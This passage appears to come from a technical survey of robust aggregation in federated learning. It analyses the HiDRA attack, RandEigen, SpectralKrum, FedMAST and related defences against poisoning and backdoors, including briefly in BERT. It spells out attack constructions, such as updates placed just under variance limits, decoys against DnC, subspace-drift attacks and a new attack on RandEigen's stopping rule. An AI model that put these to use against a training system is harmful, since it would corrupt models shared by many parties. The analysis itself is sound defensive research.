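The filter that Zhu and colleagues tested accepts any variance below a fixed threshold, and it examines each block of 1,000 coordinates separately. HiDRA, an attack that Choudhary and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, exploits both features. RandEigen, a defence published a year later, uses neither blocks nor a fixed threshold.

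### Placing updates just inside the threshold

In HiDRA, all malicious clients send the same vector. Let a be the average of the updates the clients would have sent without an attack, and let s be the direction of a, scaled to length one. Each malicious client sends

a − Zs,

which moves the average of all updates by εZ towards zero, or past zero if a is shorter than εZ.

To find the largest safe Z, the attacker adds up the variance along s. The malicious updates lie (1 − ε)Z from the new average, which contributes ε(1 − ε)²Z². The other updates contribute at most σ² through their ordinary spread, and at most ε²Z² because the new average lies εZ from a. Setting the total equal to the threshold ξ gives

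Z = √((ξ − σ²) / (ε² + ε(1 − ε)²)).

For ε = 0.2 and ξ = √20σ², the numerator is 3.47σ² and the denominator is 0.168, so Z is about 4.55σ and the bias is about 0.91σ. These values are slightly low because the sum still includes the spread of the updates the attacker replaced. The exact variance formula gives a Z of 4.8σ and a bias of 0.96σ.

The shift adds less variance in every other direction, so no direction in the block has variance above the threshold. The filter stops in its first pass, and every malicious client keeps its full weight.

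The effect on a block depends on the length of its honest average. If that average is 2σ long, the attack roughly halves it. If it is 0.5σ long, the attacked average points in the opposite direction with a length of 0.41σ, and the model moves uphill on the loss in that block. Gradients tend to shrink during training, so the attack can reverse more blocks as training goes on.

### The total error across blocks

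The attacker repeats the calculation in every block, so the total bias over K blocks is 0.91σ√K. A network with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 blocks, which gives a total bias of about 37σ. In the experiments σ² was 10⁻⁵ for every block, so this is a distance of about 0.12.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute this growth with √K to splitting the model. A filter that examined the whole update with the same σ would limit the bias to 0.91σ. But σ would be larger for the whole update, because sampling noise raises the top eigenvalue much more when there are more coordinates per client.

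Suppose honest updates are independent noise with equal variance in every coordinate. With 100 clients, the Marchenko-Pastur law puts the top eigenvalue at about 17 times the variance of one coordinate in a block of 1,000, and at about 17,000 times for all 1.7 million coordinates together. A filter calibrated the same way for the whole model would need a threshold about 1,000 times as high and would allow a bias of about 29σ, where σ is still the figure for one block. Removing the blocks would therefore reduce the attacker's maximum bias by only about a quarter, so most of the damage in this example comes from having so few clients.

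### What HiDRA did to training

The experiments trained small convolutional networks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. All the clients' data came from the same distribution. The server used Zhu and colleagues' settings for block filtering. Training lasted 100 rounds on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 400 rounds on CIFAR-10.

| Data | Parameters | Accuracy lost when attackers saw every update | Accuracy lost when they saw only their own |
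|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 points | 86 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 points | 65 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 points | 26 points |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, worse than random guessing among ten digits. The older attacks on Krum and the inner product reduced accuracy by less than five points under the same filter. No-Regret did no better than filtering, with accuracy falling 87 points on MNIST and 70 on Fashion-MNIST. It was too slow to test on CIFAR-10. The bias measured in the tenth round closely followed the predicted growth with √d.

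In the last column, the attackers estimated the honest average from the updates their own 20 clients would normally have sent. Choudhary and colleagues call the resulting loss of effectiveness relatively small, but the attack lost more than half its effect on CIFAR-10.

HiDRA also works with fewer attackers. When 5% of clients were malicious, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 74 points, about as much as with 20%. The formula helps explain this, because a smaller group's updates can lie farther from the others before reaching the variance threshold. With 5% of clients malicious, the bias per block is still 0.43σ, nearly half the bias at 20%. The other tasks were less fragile. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a little over 20 points with 10% malicious, and most of the damage on MNIST and CIFAR-10 appeared only as the malicious share rose from 10% to 20%.

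The filter removed every malicious update in the Fang attack on the trimmed mean, but it removed them one at a time, recomputing the top direction each time. This made training so slow that Choudhary and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds. An attacker who only wants to delay training could do so without changing the model.

The accuracy figures don't separate the effect of the blocks from the effect of the loose variance limit. In a block where the true honest variance is 10⁻⁶ instead of the assumed 10⁻⁵, the bias is 2.9 honest standard deviations instead of 0.91. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a separate threshold for each block would not help, since each would still have to exceed the honest variance by some factor, but they did not test this. They also concede that HiDRA is not stealthy, because its updates are identical.

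Reviewers for the conference objected that the tests covered only one type of network and left out Divide-and-Conquer (DnC). In reply, Choudhary and colleagues built a separate attack on DnC. They draw a random vector of zeros and ones, then make a second vector by swapping the zeros and ones. The two vectors are perpendicular on any subset of coordinates the server might sample. One malicious client moves its update far along the first vector, which sets the top direction, while the rest move theirs a fiftieth as far along the second.

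In a test on 1,000 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 network, DnC removed the decoy but kept all the other malicious clients, and the bias grew in proportion to the decoy's distance. The bias can grow this way only if the server accepts updates of any length, so capping their length would limit it.

### Is the cost of filtering fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that no robust rule can in general avoid the roughly d³ operations needed to find the top direction. They call this bottleneck "fundamental" and support the claim with a reduction, a proof that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another. The same bottleneck led Zhu and colleagues to use blocks.

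The reduction uses a special batch of updates. Honest updates are bell-curve noise around zero, with a typical length of √d. Half the malicious updates lie about √d out along one direction, and the other half lie equally far out along a perpendicular direction. The top direction of this batch is almost exactly the difference between those two directions. If a server had a fast aggregation rule whose bias did not depend on d, it could find the top direction as follows:

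1. Subtract the rule's output from the plain average. The result points towards the malicious updates.
2. Project every update on that result and pick the εn updates with the largest projections. These are the malicious ones.
3. Find two of them that are perpendicular, scale both to length one and subtract one from the other.

The extra steps take only about nd operations, so a fast robust rule would also give a fast method for finding the top direction of such a batch. Choudhary and colleagues know of no such method.

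In step 1, the server can replace the robust rule with the plain average, because the honest updates in this batch average roughly zero. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 10,000 coordinates, the malicious projections on the plain average are about 10 and the honest ones about 1. The server can then identify the malicious updates and compute the top direction in about nd operations without a robust rule, so the reduction does not show how slow robust rules must be.

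The figure of d³ is also misleading when there are few clients. In two footnotes, Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge approximate methods that take about n²d operations, and the inner-product method mentioned earlier gives an exact answer at about that cost:

1. Subtract the mean from each update and multiply every pair of centred updates together, coordinate by coordinate, adding up the products. This gives an n × n matrix.
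2. Find the top eigenvalue Λ of this matrix and its eigenvector u, scaled to length one.
3. The projection of client i on the top direction is √Λ times uᵢ, and the variance along that direction is Λ/n.

For the five clients A to E in the earlier example, the matrix is

[ 5  1  4  2  −12 ]
[ 1  1  2  0  −4 ]
[ 4  2  5  1  −12 ]
[ 2  0  1  1  −4 ]
[ −12  −4  −12  −4  32 ]

Its top eigenvalue is 42 and its eigenvector is (0.33, 0.11, 0.33, 0.11, −0.87). Multiplying the eigenvector by √42 gives the same projections as before: 2.12, 0.71, 2.12, 0.71 and −5.66. Dividing 42 by 5 gives the same variance as before, 8.4.

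The server needs to compute these products only once. It can then remove or reweight clients and adjust the mean using only the small matrix, so each later pass takes about n³ operations, or a million for 100 clients. Computing the inner products for 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters would take about 2.5 seconds at the speed implied by Choudhary and colleagues' estimate of 150 seconds for 10,000 coordinates.

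Theoretical papers rarely point out this shortcut because they usually assume more samples than dimensions. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) gives the running time of one version of filtering as at least n²d, then rewrites it as d³/ε² because its theory requires n to be at least of order d/ε. A federated round has far fewer clients than that, so n²d is much smaller than d³.

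### Estimators that run in nearly linear time

Reading n updates of d numbers takes nd operations, so the ideal robust method would take little longer. Cheng and colleagues were the first to come close. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true mean and looks for client weights that make the variance around the guess as small as possible in every direction, with no weight above 1/((1 − ε)n). If suitable weights exist, the weighted average is a good estimate. If they don't, the algorithm uses the failed search to find the direction in which the guess is wrong, and moves to a better one.

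The running time is nd times logarithmic factors and a power of 1/ε. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, give that power as 1/ε⁶, which is 15,625 for ε = 0.2. With 100 clients, computing the inner products would be much faster.

Dong and colleagues removed this factor by changing how filtering scores the clients. Their method scores all the suspicious directions together instead of using a separate pass for each. If Σ is the covariance matrix and μ the mean, client i gets the score

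τᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)ᵀU(xᵢ − μ), where U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ).

The matrix U gives each eigenvector of Σ a weight that rises exponentially with its eigenvalue, and the weights add up to one. When α is zero, all directions count equally and the score depends only on the update's distance from the mean. When α is very large, only the direction with the largest eigenvalue counts.

In the earlier decoy example, scoring by the top direction alone missed the sixteen attackers that were not decoys. With two parameters and α = 0.1, the new score is about 301 for a decoy, 6.3 for each of those sixteen and 1.2 for a typical honest client, so both groups of attackers score well above a typical honest client in the first pass.

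Choudhary and colleagues argue that neither method gets around the bottleneck. Their objection to the first is reasonable, because that method relies on solvers for a type of optimisation problem that Dong and colleagues also considered impractical. They say the analysis of the second relies on knowing how many directions the attackers have corrupted, but the main theorem in Dong and colleagues' paper does not require this. Diakonikolas and Kane also list the second method as a nearly linear-time estimator built on filtering.

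Neither method offers a useful guarantee for a typical federated round. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues for updates with bounded variance needs on the order of d log d/ε samples. With 1.7 million parameters and ε = 0.2, that is about 120 million clients, ignoring the constant factor. The error bound of Dong and colleagues allows any number of clients but includes the usual sampling-noise term of order √(d/n), which is 130 for the same model and 100 clients. Their largest experiments tested outlier detection in 8,192 dimensions, so the method's practical value for large networks is unproven.

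### How RandEigen works

Lee and colleagues presented RandEigen at the CCS security conference in 2025. Two of them, Kolluri and Saxena, had also worked on HiDRA. Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first aggregation rule with a near-optimal bias bound and a running time close to nd, but Dong and colleagues published one in 2019. RandEigen is simpler than the earlier rule, and Lee's team tested it on neural networks.

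The server has to supply ε but not the honest variance. Each round works as follows:

1. Multiply the n × d matrix of updates by a random matrix with k columns, where k = 100 log d. This shortens each update to k numbers while roughly preserving the distances between updates.
2. Estimate the top eigenvalue and direction of the shortened updates by power iteration.
3. Stop if the eigenvalue has changed by no more than one part in 100,000 since the previous pass, or if no more than (1 − 5ε)n clients remain.
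4. Otherwise, remove each client with a probability equal to its distance from the mean along the top direction, divided by the largest such distance. Return to step 2, for at most 2εn passes.
5. Average the full updates of the remaining clients.

Power iteration starts from a random vector and keeps multiplying it by the covariance matrix, which stretches the vector most along the top direction. With the matrix from the five-client example, (1, 0) becomes (4.4, 4) and then (35.36, 35.2), which is almost on the diagonal. It converges more slowly when the two largest eigenvalues are close. With its settings, RandEigen does about 40 multiplications.

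Random projection takes fewer operations than computing exact inner products only when the number of clients, n, exceeds k, the length of the shortened updates. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, k is far larger than n. It is about 1,250 for the image networks, which have about 262,000 parameters, and about 1,870 for the language model BERT. Projecting the updates takes ndk operations, while computing their exact inner products takes n²d. With 100 updates from the image networks, projection therefore takes about 12 times as many operations, and with the 20 clients in the BERT experiments it takes more than 90 times as many.

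### Results under HiDRA and other attacks

In the image tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. For BERT, which the clients fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, 4 of 20 were malicious. The table shows accuracy under HiDRA.

| Task | RandEigen | Block filtering | No-Regret | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
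| Film reviews (BERT) | 92.7% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 44.8% |

RandEigen stops HiDRA because it examines the whole update. In each block, the attack adds about 3.3σ² to the variance, just too little to exceed the block's threshold. Across the 262 blocks of an image network, these shifts add up to about 870σ² along a single direction. If the noise were equal and independent, the top eigenvalue for honest clients' whole updates would be only about 160σ², so the malicious clients are easy to detect.

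RandEigen did about as well as block filtering against most attacks that were not designed to defeat either defence. It did better against a targeted attack on MNIST, which succeeded 10% of the time under RandEigen, 30% under block filtering and every time under plain averaging. A backdoor in BERT's word representations succeeded 6.6% of the time under RandEigen and 100% without a defence. When no one attacked, RandEigen reduced accuracy by at most two points. Lee and colleagues exclude attacks that achieve their aim without a large bias.

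On MNIST under HiDRA, RandEigen took 2.1 seconds per round and block filtering took 37.5. Larger blocks would have widened the gap, since filtering took 77 seconds with blocks of 2,000 coordinates and 263 seconds with blocks of 5,000. Yet the larger size would divide the factor of √K by only 2.2. When both methods processed updates whole, RandEigen was about 15 times as fast for updates of 1,000 coordinates and more than 300 times as fast for 9,000.

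These comparisons use a filter that builds the full covariance matrix, so they don't show that RandEigen is faster than filtering by inner products. The times for BERT are also doubtful. Block filtering supposedly took 37.47 seconds under HiDRA, exactly as long as for MNIST, although BERT has about 500 times as many parameters as the MNIST model.

### How many honest clients RandEigen removes

RandEigen removes more honest clients because it uses distance instead of squared distance. The distances on the two sides of the mean always add up to the same total. If the εn malicious clients sit together at the largest distance, one pass removes all of them and, on average, εn honest clients. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, it removes an average of 20 honest clients, whereas using squared distances would remove about five.

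An independent test produced similar figures. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, studied clients who train on text containing a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that can later prove their data went into the model. A server operator can try to erase this proof by using RandEigen to remove those clients. In the test, 30 clients fine-tuned small language models. The numbers of removed clients in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

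| Clients with watermarked text | Of these, removed | All clients removed | Share of removals without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 54% |
| 9 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 50% |

About half of the removed clients had no watermark, as the calculation predicts for one pass. The model's evaluation loss rose by at most 0.34%, so losing these clients did little harm. The watermark became undetectable in every test.

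When all clients trained on generated text and the watermark introduced no detectable shift, RandEigen still removed about 40% of the watermarking clients. The percentages imply that it removed roughly 11 of the 30 clients per round. One pass would again remove about this many, because along the top direction a typical client is about a third as far from the mean as the farthest one.

It is unclear why so few clients were removed in the first set of tests. Removing the outliers should make the top eigenvalue fall sharply. Under the published rules, that drop triggers another pass, and each further pass should remove about a third of the remaining clients. Judging by the counts, the loop seems to have usually stopped after one pass, so the code may differ from the published procedure.

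The question matters because two of the three stopping rules do little in the main experiments. The rule that stops when (1 − 5ε)n clients remain has no effect at ε = 0.2, where that number is zero. The eigenvalue rule should rarely apply either, because each pass removes at least the farthest client, which almost always changes the eigenvalue by more than one part in 100,000. The target error for power iteration is also about 10%, far too coarse for such a precise comparison. Followed literally, the procedure could leave only a handful of the 80 honest clients. When clients hold similar data, this loss would be hard to detect from accuracy.

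### What the proof covers

The bias bound applies only when ε is at most 1/12, about 8%, while the main results are for 20%. Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen kept working with up to 33% of clients malicious, but the theorem doesn't explain that success.

Within its range, the theorem bounds the expected bias by

√20(2/ε + 2)σ.

This bound is about 116σ at ε = 1/12, roughly 400 times the optimal order of σ√ε. It grows as the fraction of attackers falls, reaching 188σ at 5% and 903σ at 1%. It does not depend on d, but it is "near-optimal" only if ε is treated as a constant.

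Sampling noise weakens the theorem's bound further. For 100 clients, 1.7 million parameters and equal noise in every coordinate, σ is about 131 times the standard deviation of one coordinate, so the bound at ε = 1/12 is about 15,000 of those standard deviations. A typical honest update lies only about 1,300 of them from the true average, so a server that used one randomly chosen honest client's update would have a smaller error than the theorem allows.

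### An attack on the stopping rule

HiDRA was the only adaptive attack in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and it targets a fixed threshold that RandEigen doesn't have. The clients in Huang and colleagues' tests were not trying to evade the defence. Neither group tested an attack designed to make the eigenvalue settle too early.

Such an attack is easy to construct against the version of RandEigen without random projection, which is the version the bias theorem covers. Suppose 92 of 100 clients are honest, with an average of zero and a variance of σ² in every direction. The eight malicious clients send the following:

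| Malicious clients | Updates | Variance in pass 1 | Variance in pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000σ and −10,000σ along the first axis | 2,000,000σ² | about σ² |
| 2 | 9,899.5σ and −9,899.5σ along the second axis | 1,960,000σ² | 2,000,000σ² |
| 4 | 5,000σ along the third axis | 960,000σ² | 980,000σ² |

In the first pass, the top direction is the first axis, so the server removes the two clients there. It almost certainly removes no one else, because an honest client's chance of removal is around one in 10,000. With 98 clients left, the variance along the second axis rises to exactly the previous top eigenvalue. This meets the server's test for a settled eigenvalue, so it stops filtering. The four clients on the third axis remain and shift the average by 204σ.

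The theorem's bound for 8% malicious clients is 121σ, so the example contradicts it. Multiplying all the malicious updates by ten would make the bias ten times as large. The proof wrongly infers a small bias from an unchanged eigenvalue. According to the proof, the eigenvalue falls on average while the bias is large, but two consecutive values can still match in a particular run.

The full version of RandEigen would usually defeat this attack. Random projection changes the squared length of each axis by about 4%, in a way the attacker can't predict, so the two eigenvalues would match closely enough for the server to stop in only about one round in 7,000. In the other rounds, the server would continue and find the remaining attackers.

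The projection, which RandEigen includes for speed, therefore also provides some security. A server that replaced it with exact inner products, which take less computation for 100 clients, would also have to replace the stopping rule. The server could go back to a variance threshold, or cap the length of updates so that no client could send one 10,000σ long.

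## Judging updates against past rounds or a trained model

RandEigen, filtering and Divide-and-Conquer (DnC) all use the current batch to estimate what is normal. That batch may contain only ten updates, and the attackers supply some of them. A server can instead learn what honest updates look like, either by training a detector beforehand or by keeping a record of earlier rounds. This gives it far more examples, which this round's attackers can't change. But the examples may be out of date, differ from what honest clients send, or include malicious updates.

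### An autoencoder trained at the server

An early defence of this kind, from 2020, uses a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one that compresses its input to a short code and one that rebuilds the input from that code. The variational kind adds some randomness to the code, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. An autoencoder trained on honest updates learns to rebuild the patterns they share and rebuilds anything else poorly, so the server can use the reconstruction error as an outlier score.

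The server can't collect training examples from clients it doesn't trust, so it trains the model itself on a public dataset for the same task and records the updates. It then trains the autoencoder on those updates, without any examples of attacks. In each round of federated training, it scores every client and discards those with above-average scores.

The published tests covered image classification and sentiment analysis, using three types of model and clients whose data differed. The defence removed nearly all the harm from both untargeted and targeted attacks.

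The server recomputes the threshold each round as the average error, so it doesn't have to guess how many clients are malicious. If 80 honest clients have errors of about 1 and 20 malicious ones have errors of 5, the average is about 1.8, which separates the two groups. Without an attack, however, the average falls in the middle of the honest errors, and the server discards roughly half the clients. The average is also easy to manipulate. If one malicious client sends an update with an error of 1,000 and the other nineteen have errors of 10, the threshold rises to about 12.7 and those nineteen get through.

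The need for public data is a greater limitation, because a server that has suitable data could use them in other ways, as FLTrust does. *FedNIA* (2025) avoids this need by training an autoencoder on the activations (neuron outputs) of the current global model. The server updates the autoencoder every round and rejects clients whose models produce activations that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. This works only while the global model is mostly uncorrupted, and the method assumes that most clients are honest.

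### SpectralKrum's record of past averages

Principal component analysis (PCA) provides a simpler counterpart to reconstruction error that needs no neural network. It finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, in decreasing order of variance, and the first r directions span a subspace. An autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder learns the same subspace, and its reconstruction error is the part of the input that lies outside it.

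*SpectralKrum* builds such a subspace from the aggregates of earlier rounds. If U is the matrix whose columns are the r directions, each of length one, the residual energy of an update d is

ρ(d) = ‖d − UUᵀd‖.

For example, if the subspace is the line along (1, 1), the update (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which is in the subspace, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. The update's residual energy is the length of (1, −1), or 1.41.

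After three opening rounds in which it takes the coordinate-wise median, the server follows these steps:

1. Take the last 50 aggregates, subtract their mean, and set aside the five longest and five shortest of the resulting vectors.
2. Apply PCA to the remaining 40 to get the subspace.
3. Compute the residual energy of the past aggregates and set a limit τ at the 98th percentile.
4. Project the clients' updates onto the subspace and run Multi-Krum on the projections. With ten clients, two of them assumed malicious, this keeps six.
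5. Drop any of the six whose residual energy exceeds τ. If none are left, keep the one with the least.
6. Average the survivors and add the result to the record in place of the oldest entry.

The method needs no public data, but it has to store 50 past aggregates. For a model with a billion parameters, that takes about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

The idea depends on honest training staying close to a small subspace. Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022), in *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning*, found good evidence for this in ordinary centralised training. They trained several kinds of network, collected the gradient from each pass over the data, and counted how many principal components were needed to explain 95% or 99% of the variance. The count was often a tenth of the number of gradients. Gradients from neighbouring passes also pointed in similar directions,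 and the similarity faded gradually with distance between passes.

Those gradients came from full passes over a whole dataset, which averages out much of the noise. An update from one client with only a few kinds of image is much noisier and may point in a very different direction. When Azam and colleagues applied their finding to federated learning, they had each client compare its new gradient with one of its own earlier gradients, which requires a weaker assumption about the data than a subspace common to all clients.

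### Buffer-drift: turning the subspace slowly

An attacker who can influence the aggregates can influence the record. In the buffer-drift attack, which *SpectralKrum* introduces, each malicious client sends

b + εv,

where b is an ordinary honest update, v is the direction the attacker wants and ε (here a step size, not the share of malicious clients) starts small and grows slowly. Each update stays under the limit, but some of the shift gets into the aggregate, and over many rounds the subspace turns towards v. If v was at right angles to the subspace at first, a step of length 1 along it has a residual energy of 1. Once the subspace has turned 30 degrees towards v, the figure is 0.87, and at 60 degrees it is 0.5. The attacker can then take larger steps.

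The attack works only if ε grows. The server subtracts the mean of the record before it looks for directions, so a shift that is the same in every past round cancels out, while a growing shift turns the subspace. Suppose each aggregate carries independent noise of length L and the subspace contains all the differences among the 40 retained aggregates. If the shift in the aggregate rises steadily from zero to L/2 over those rounds, about 45% of the squared length of v ends up inside the subspace. If the shift rises to L, the figure is 77%.

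The same weakness was known in another field before federated learning. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that monitored traffic on a backbone computer network. It learned a four-component subspace from a week of measurements and raised an alarm when too much traffic fell outside that subspace. An attacker who controlled one node added junk traffic along a route during that week, then flooded the route the week after. The detector missed 4% of floods when it had learned from clean data, but 24% when the junk had increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 10%. In a slower version called "Boiling Frog", increases of 5% a week over three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. Using more components did not help the detector.

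### Adaptive-steer: hiding the harm inside the subspace

Unlike buffer-drift, adaptive-steer leaves the subspace unchanged. The attacker estimates the subspace, picks a harmful direction such as the reverse of the honest average, and splits it into a part inside the subspace and a part outside. The attacker keeps the inside part as it is, rescales the outside part to length τ so that the update only just passes, and sends the sum.

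If the subspace is the first axis and the residual limit is 1, a harmful vector of (−3, 4) becomes (−3, 1). The limit removes three quarters of the part outside the subspace but leaves the part inside unchanged, however large it is.

The subspace is easy to estimate. When the server updates the global model by adding the aggregate to it, the difference between two successive global models is the aggregate. Attackers with a client in every round can therefore rebuild the server's record of past aggregates exactly.

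Only the Krum step remains as an obstacle, and adaptive-steer doesn't try to evade it. An attacker could evade it by choosing how far to move inside the subspace. Suppose that honest projections lie a distance R from their centre in unrelated directions, and that two of ten clients are malicious and send the same vector at a distance D from that centre. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours, and keeps the updates with the lowest scores. A malicious update has the other malicious update at distance zero and five honest neighbours, so its score is 5(D² + R²). An honest update scores about 6 × 2R² = 12R². The malicious updates therefore score lower while D is below about 1.18R, and they make up two of the six that Krum keeps. At that distance, the average of the six is off by 0.39R, compared with 0.24R for a plain average of all ten.

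An attacker can also get past the residual limit without knowing the subspace. Residual energy is a length, so an update and its exact reverse have the same residual energy. A client that computes an honest update and flips every sign therefore passes the limit whenever the honest update would have passed. *SpectralKrum* lists sign-flipping among the attacks that leave detectable spectral anomalies, but only the Krum step could protect against it.

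### The comparison on CIFAR-10

The experiments used a small network with about 10,000 parameters. In each round the server drew 10 of 100 clients, and two of those drawn were malicious. The experiments split each class of image among the clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, a standard way to simulate dissimilar data. At 0.1, most clients hold only a few of the ten classes.

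The table gives the average accuracy over all rounds, which is lower than the final accuracy. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The DnC variant filters clients by the size of their projections. Label flipping poisons the training data with wrong labels. The standard-deviation shift resembles the A Little Is Enough attack, although *SpectralKrum* calls it min-max.

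| Attack | SpectralKrum | Multi-Krum | DnC variant | Geometric median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 51.7% | 51.6% | 57.8% | 55.2% |
| Adaptive-steer | 49.7% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 39.6% | 45.2% |
| Buffer-drift | 47.5% | 47.5% | 49.8% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| Label flipping | 39.0% | 50.4% | 50.5% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| Sign flipping | 49.7% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 52.1% | 49.1% |
| Standard-deviation shift | 48.7% | 50.8% | 50.9% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
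| Lowest figure | 39.0% | 47.5% | 49.8% | 39.6% | 45.2% |

The figures don't support the conclusion in *SpectralKrum*'s discussion that the method matches or exceeds both the DnC variant and Multi-Krum under the two attacks that target subspaces. The DnC variant is ahead under both attacks, and SpectralKrum leads Multi-Krum only under buffer-drift, by 0.05 points.

Multi-Krum is the most informative comparison, because SpectralKrum is essentially Multi-Krum with a learned subspace and a residual limit added. SpectralKrum did no better than Multi-Krum under any of the attacks and did 7 points worse when nobody attacked. It was also slower, taking 1.3 seconds per round, against 0.17 seconds for the DnC variant and 0.008 for Multi-Krum.

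Multi-Krum also lost less than a point under adaptive-steer, which suggests that the malicious updates were far enough from the honest ones for ordinary distance measures to detect them. The attack did most of its damage to rules it was not designed for. The geometric median lost 18 points and the trimmed mean lost 10. A DnC variant that sorts clients into clusters ended at 24.7%, though sign flipping reduced it even further.

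SpectralKrum trails the geometric median by 13 points without an attack and by 18 under label flipping, so the flipped labels can account for only about 5 points of what looks like its worst failure. *SpectralKrum* attributes the failure to updates that stay within the honest subspace. The other four rules in the table lost at most 1.3 points, so label flipping with two clients in ten was hardly a threat.

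SpectralKrum also did better under four of these five attacks than with no attack. A gain of 3 to 5 points in accuracy under attack suggests either that results vary widely between runs or that the defence has a fault that attacks happen to lessen. The comparison includes no spread for the repeated runs, so the first explanation can't be ruled out.

The table provides limited evidence about attackers who know the defence, for two reasons. The comparison omits Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's adaptive attack on DnC, on the grounds that it needs too much coordination between clients, so the DnC figures do not include the hardest test of that defence. The attackers also never react to what the server does, and *SpectralKrum* concedes that adversaries who track the subspace as it changes might do more damage.

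### A limit for averages, applied to single clients

The loss of accuracy without an attack probably occurs because the server computes the limit τ from past aggregates, which are averages of up to six updates, and then applies it to the updates of individual clients. If the parts of six updates that lie outside the subspace are unrelated, their average is 1/√6, or about 0.41, times as long as a typical one. An ordinary honest client would then have about 2.4 times the residual energy of an ordinary aggregate and would fail the test. Dissimilar data make the problem worse, because a client with two classes of image is likely to differ from the average in directions the record doesn't contain.

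When all six candidates fail, the server keeps only the one with the least residual energy, so the model learns from a single client in that round, as it would under Krum. Krum averaged just 26.8% without an attack in this comparison. SpectralKrum's 44.5% lies between that and Multi-Krum's 51.7%, as one would expect if the server often kept only one or two clients. Keeping so few would also help explain the loss under label flipping, since a malicious client that survives alone determines the whole aggregate. The experiments did not include a version without the limit, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

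The fault may partly correct itself. When a single client's update becomes the aggregate, it enters the record with its full noise and can raise later limits. Malicious updates that enter the record could also raise those limits, which is one way an attack might improve accuracy.

The default settings have a second problem. They specify 50 directions, but after setting aside ten of the 50 past aggregates, the server has 40 vectors, which can span at most 40 directions. Most of the suggested range for this setting, 20 to 100, is therefore out of reach. According to the text of *SpectralKrum*, the server falls back on the coordinate-wise median whenever the setting exceeds the number of directions the past aggregates can supply. If the code had done that, SpectralKrum would have used the median in every round and had the same results, but under adaptive-steer it averaged 49.7% and the median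 35.7%. The published pseudocode has no such fallback, and the code most likely kept as many directions as it could find.

In that case the subspace contains every difference between the 40 retained aggregates, including their noise. Those 40 all have the same residual energy, which comes only from their common mean, so the server can estimate how far a normal update strays only from the ten aggregates it set aside. The 98th percentile of 50 values is almost exactly the second highest, so the limit would come from one of those ten, although the server had excluded them as possible products of an attack.

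An attacker can exploit a residual-energy limit that honest clients fail. A malicious update that lies entirely within the subspace has no residual energy, so it passes. If it is also within 1.18R of the honest centre, it passes the Krum step and may be the only kind of update left. The aggregate would then be off by the full 1.18R instead of 0.39R. No published attack on SpectralKrum combines these two steps.

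A server could remove the mismatch by using individual updates it had accepted earlier to calibrate the limit, and by testing the limit on rounds it did not use to build the subspace. It would have to store more data, including at least a summary of each update.

### Comparing clients with earlier clients

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents FedMAST, a backdoor defence that compares new updates with a summary of past ones. It reduces each update to 22 features, such as its length, its agreement with the other updates, and how much of the change falls in the last layers. For each feature, the server stores the median and typical spread among clients it accepted in the past. To compute a new client's historical score, the server measures how many spreads each feature lies from its median. It then groups the features into five families, averages the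 two largest deviations in each family, and takes the highest average.

History has one vote among three. The other two scores compare the client with the rest of the round, one looking at features separately and the other at pairs of features that an attacker would find hard to disguise together. The server normally rejects a client when at least two of the three scores are too high. (FedMAST also tracks each client from round to round, which matters mostly for backdoors that build up slowly.)

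To protect the record, the server adds nothing to it after a suspicious round, and after other rounds it adds only clients whose overall score was at or below the median. If the whole round lies very far from the record, the server stops using distance from the record to choose between clients, since training has probably moved on. Because the record takes in only the less unusual half of the clients in those other rounds, it will understate how much honest clients vary, and the server could become stricter over time.

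The main experiments started from a frozen record of 50 rounds in which nobody attacked, so they did not test what happens when an attacker poisons the record. On CIFAR-10, with 10 of 100 clients per round and data much less skewed than in the SpectralKrum tests, the backdoors worked on 0.9% to 2.6% of triggered images across six attacks. But 50 rounds known to be clean are a form of trusted data, and few operators of an open system could vouch for them.

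In one run, FedMAST had no frozen record and the attacker was active from the first round. It accepted the malicious updates in its two warm-up rounds, and the backdoor then worked about 20% of the time. From the third round on, FedMAST rejected all 98 malicious updates. This is encouraging, but the attack enlarges its updates and is fairly conspicuous. A slow attack like buffer-drift would be a harder test of the rolling record.

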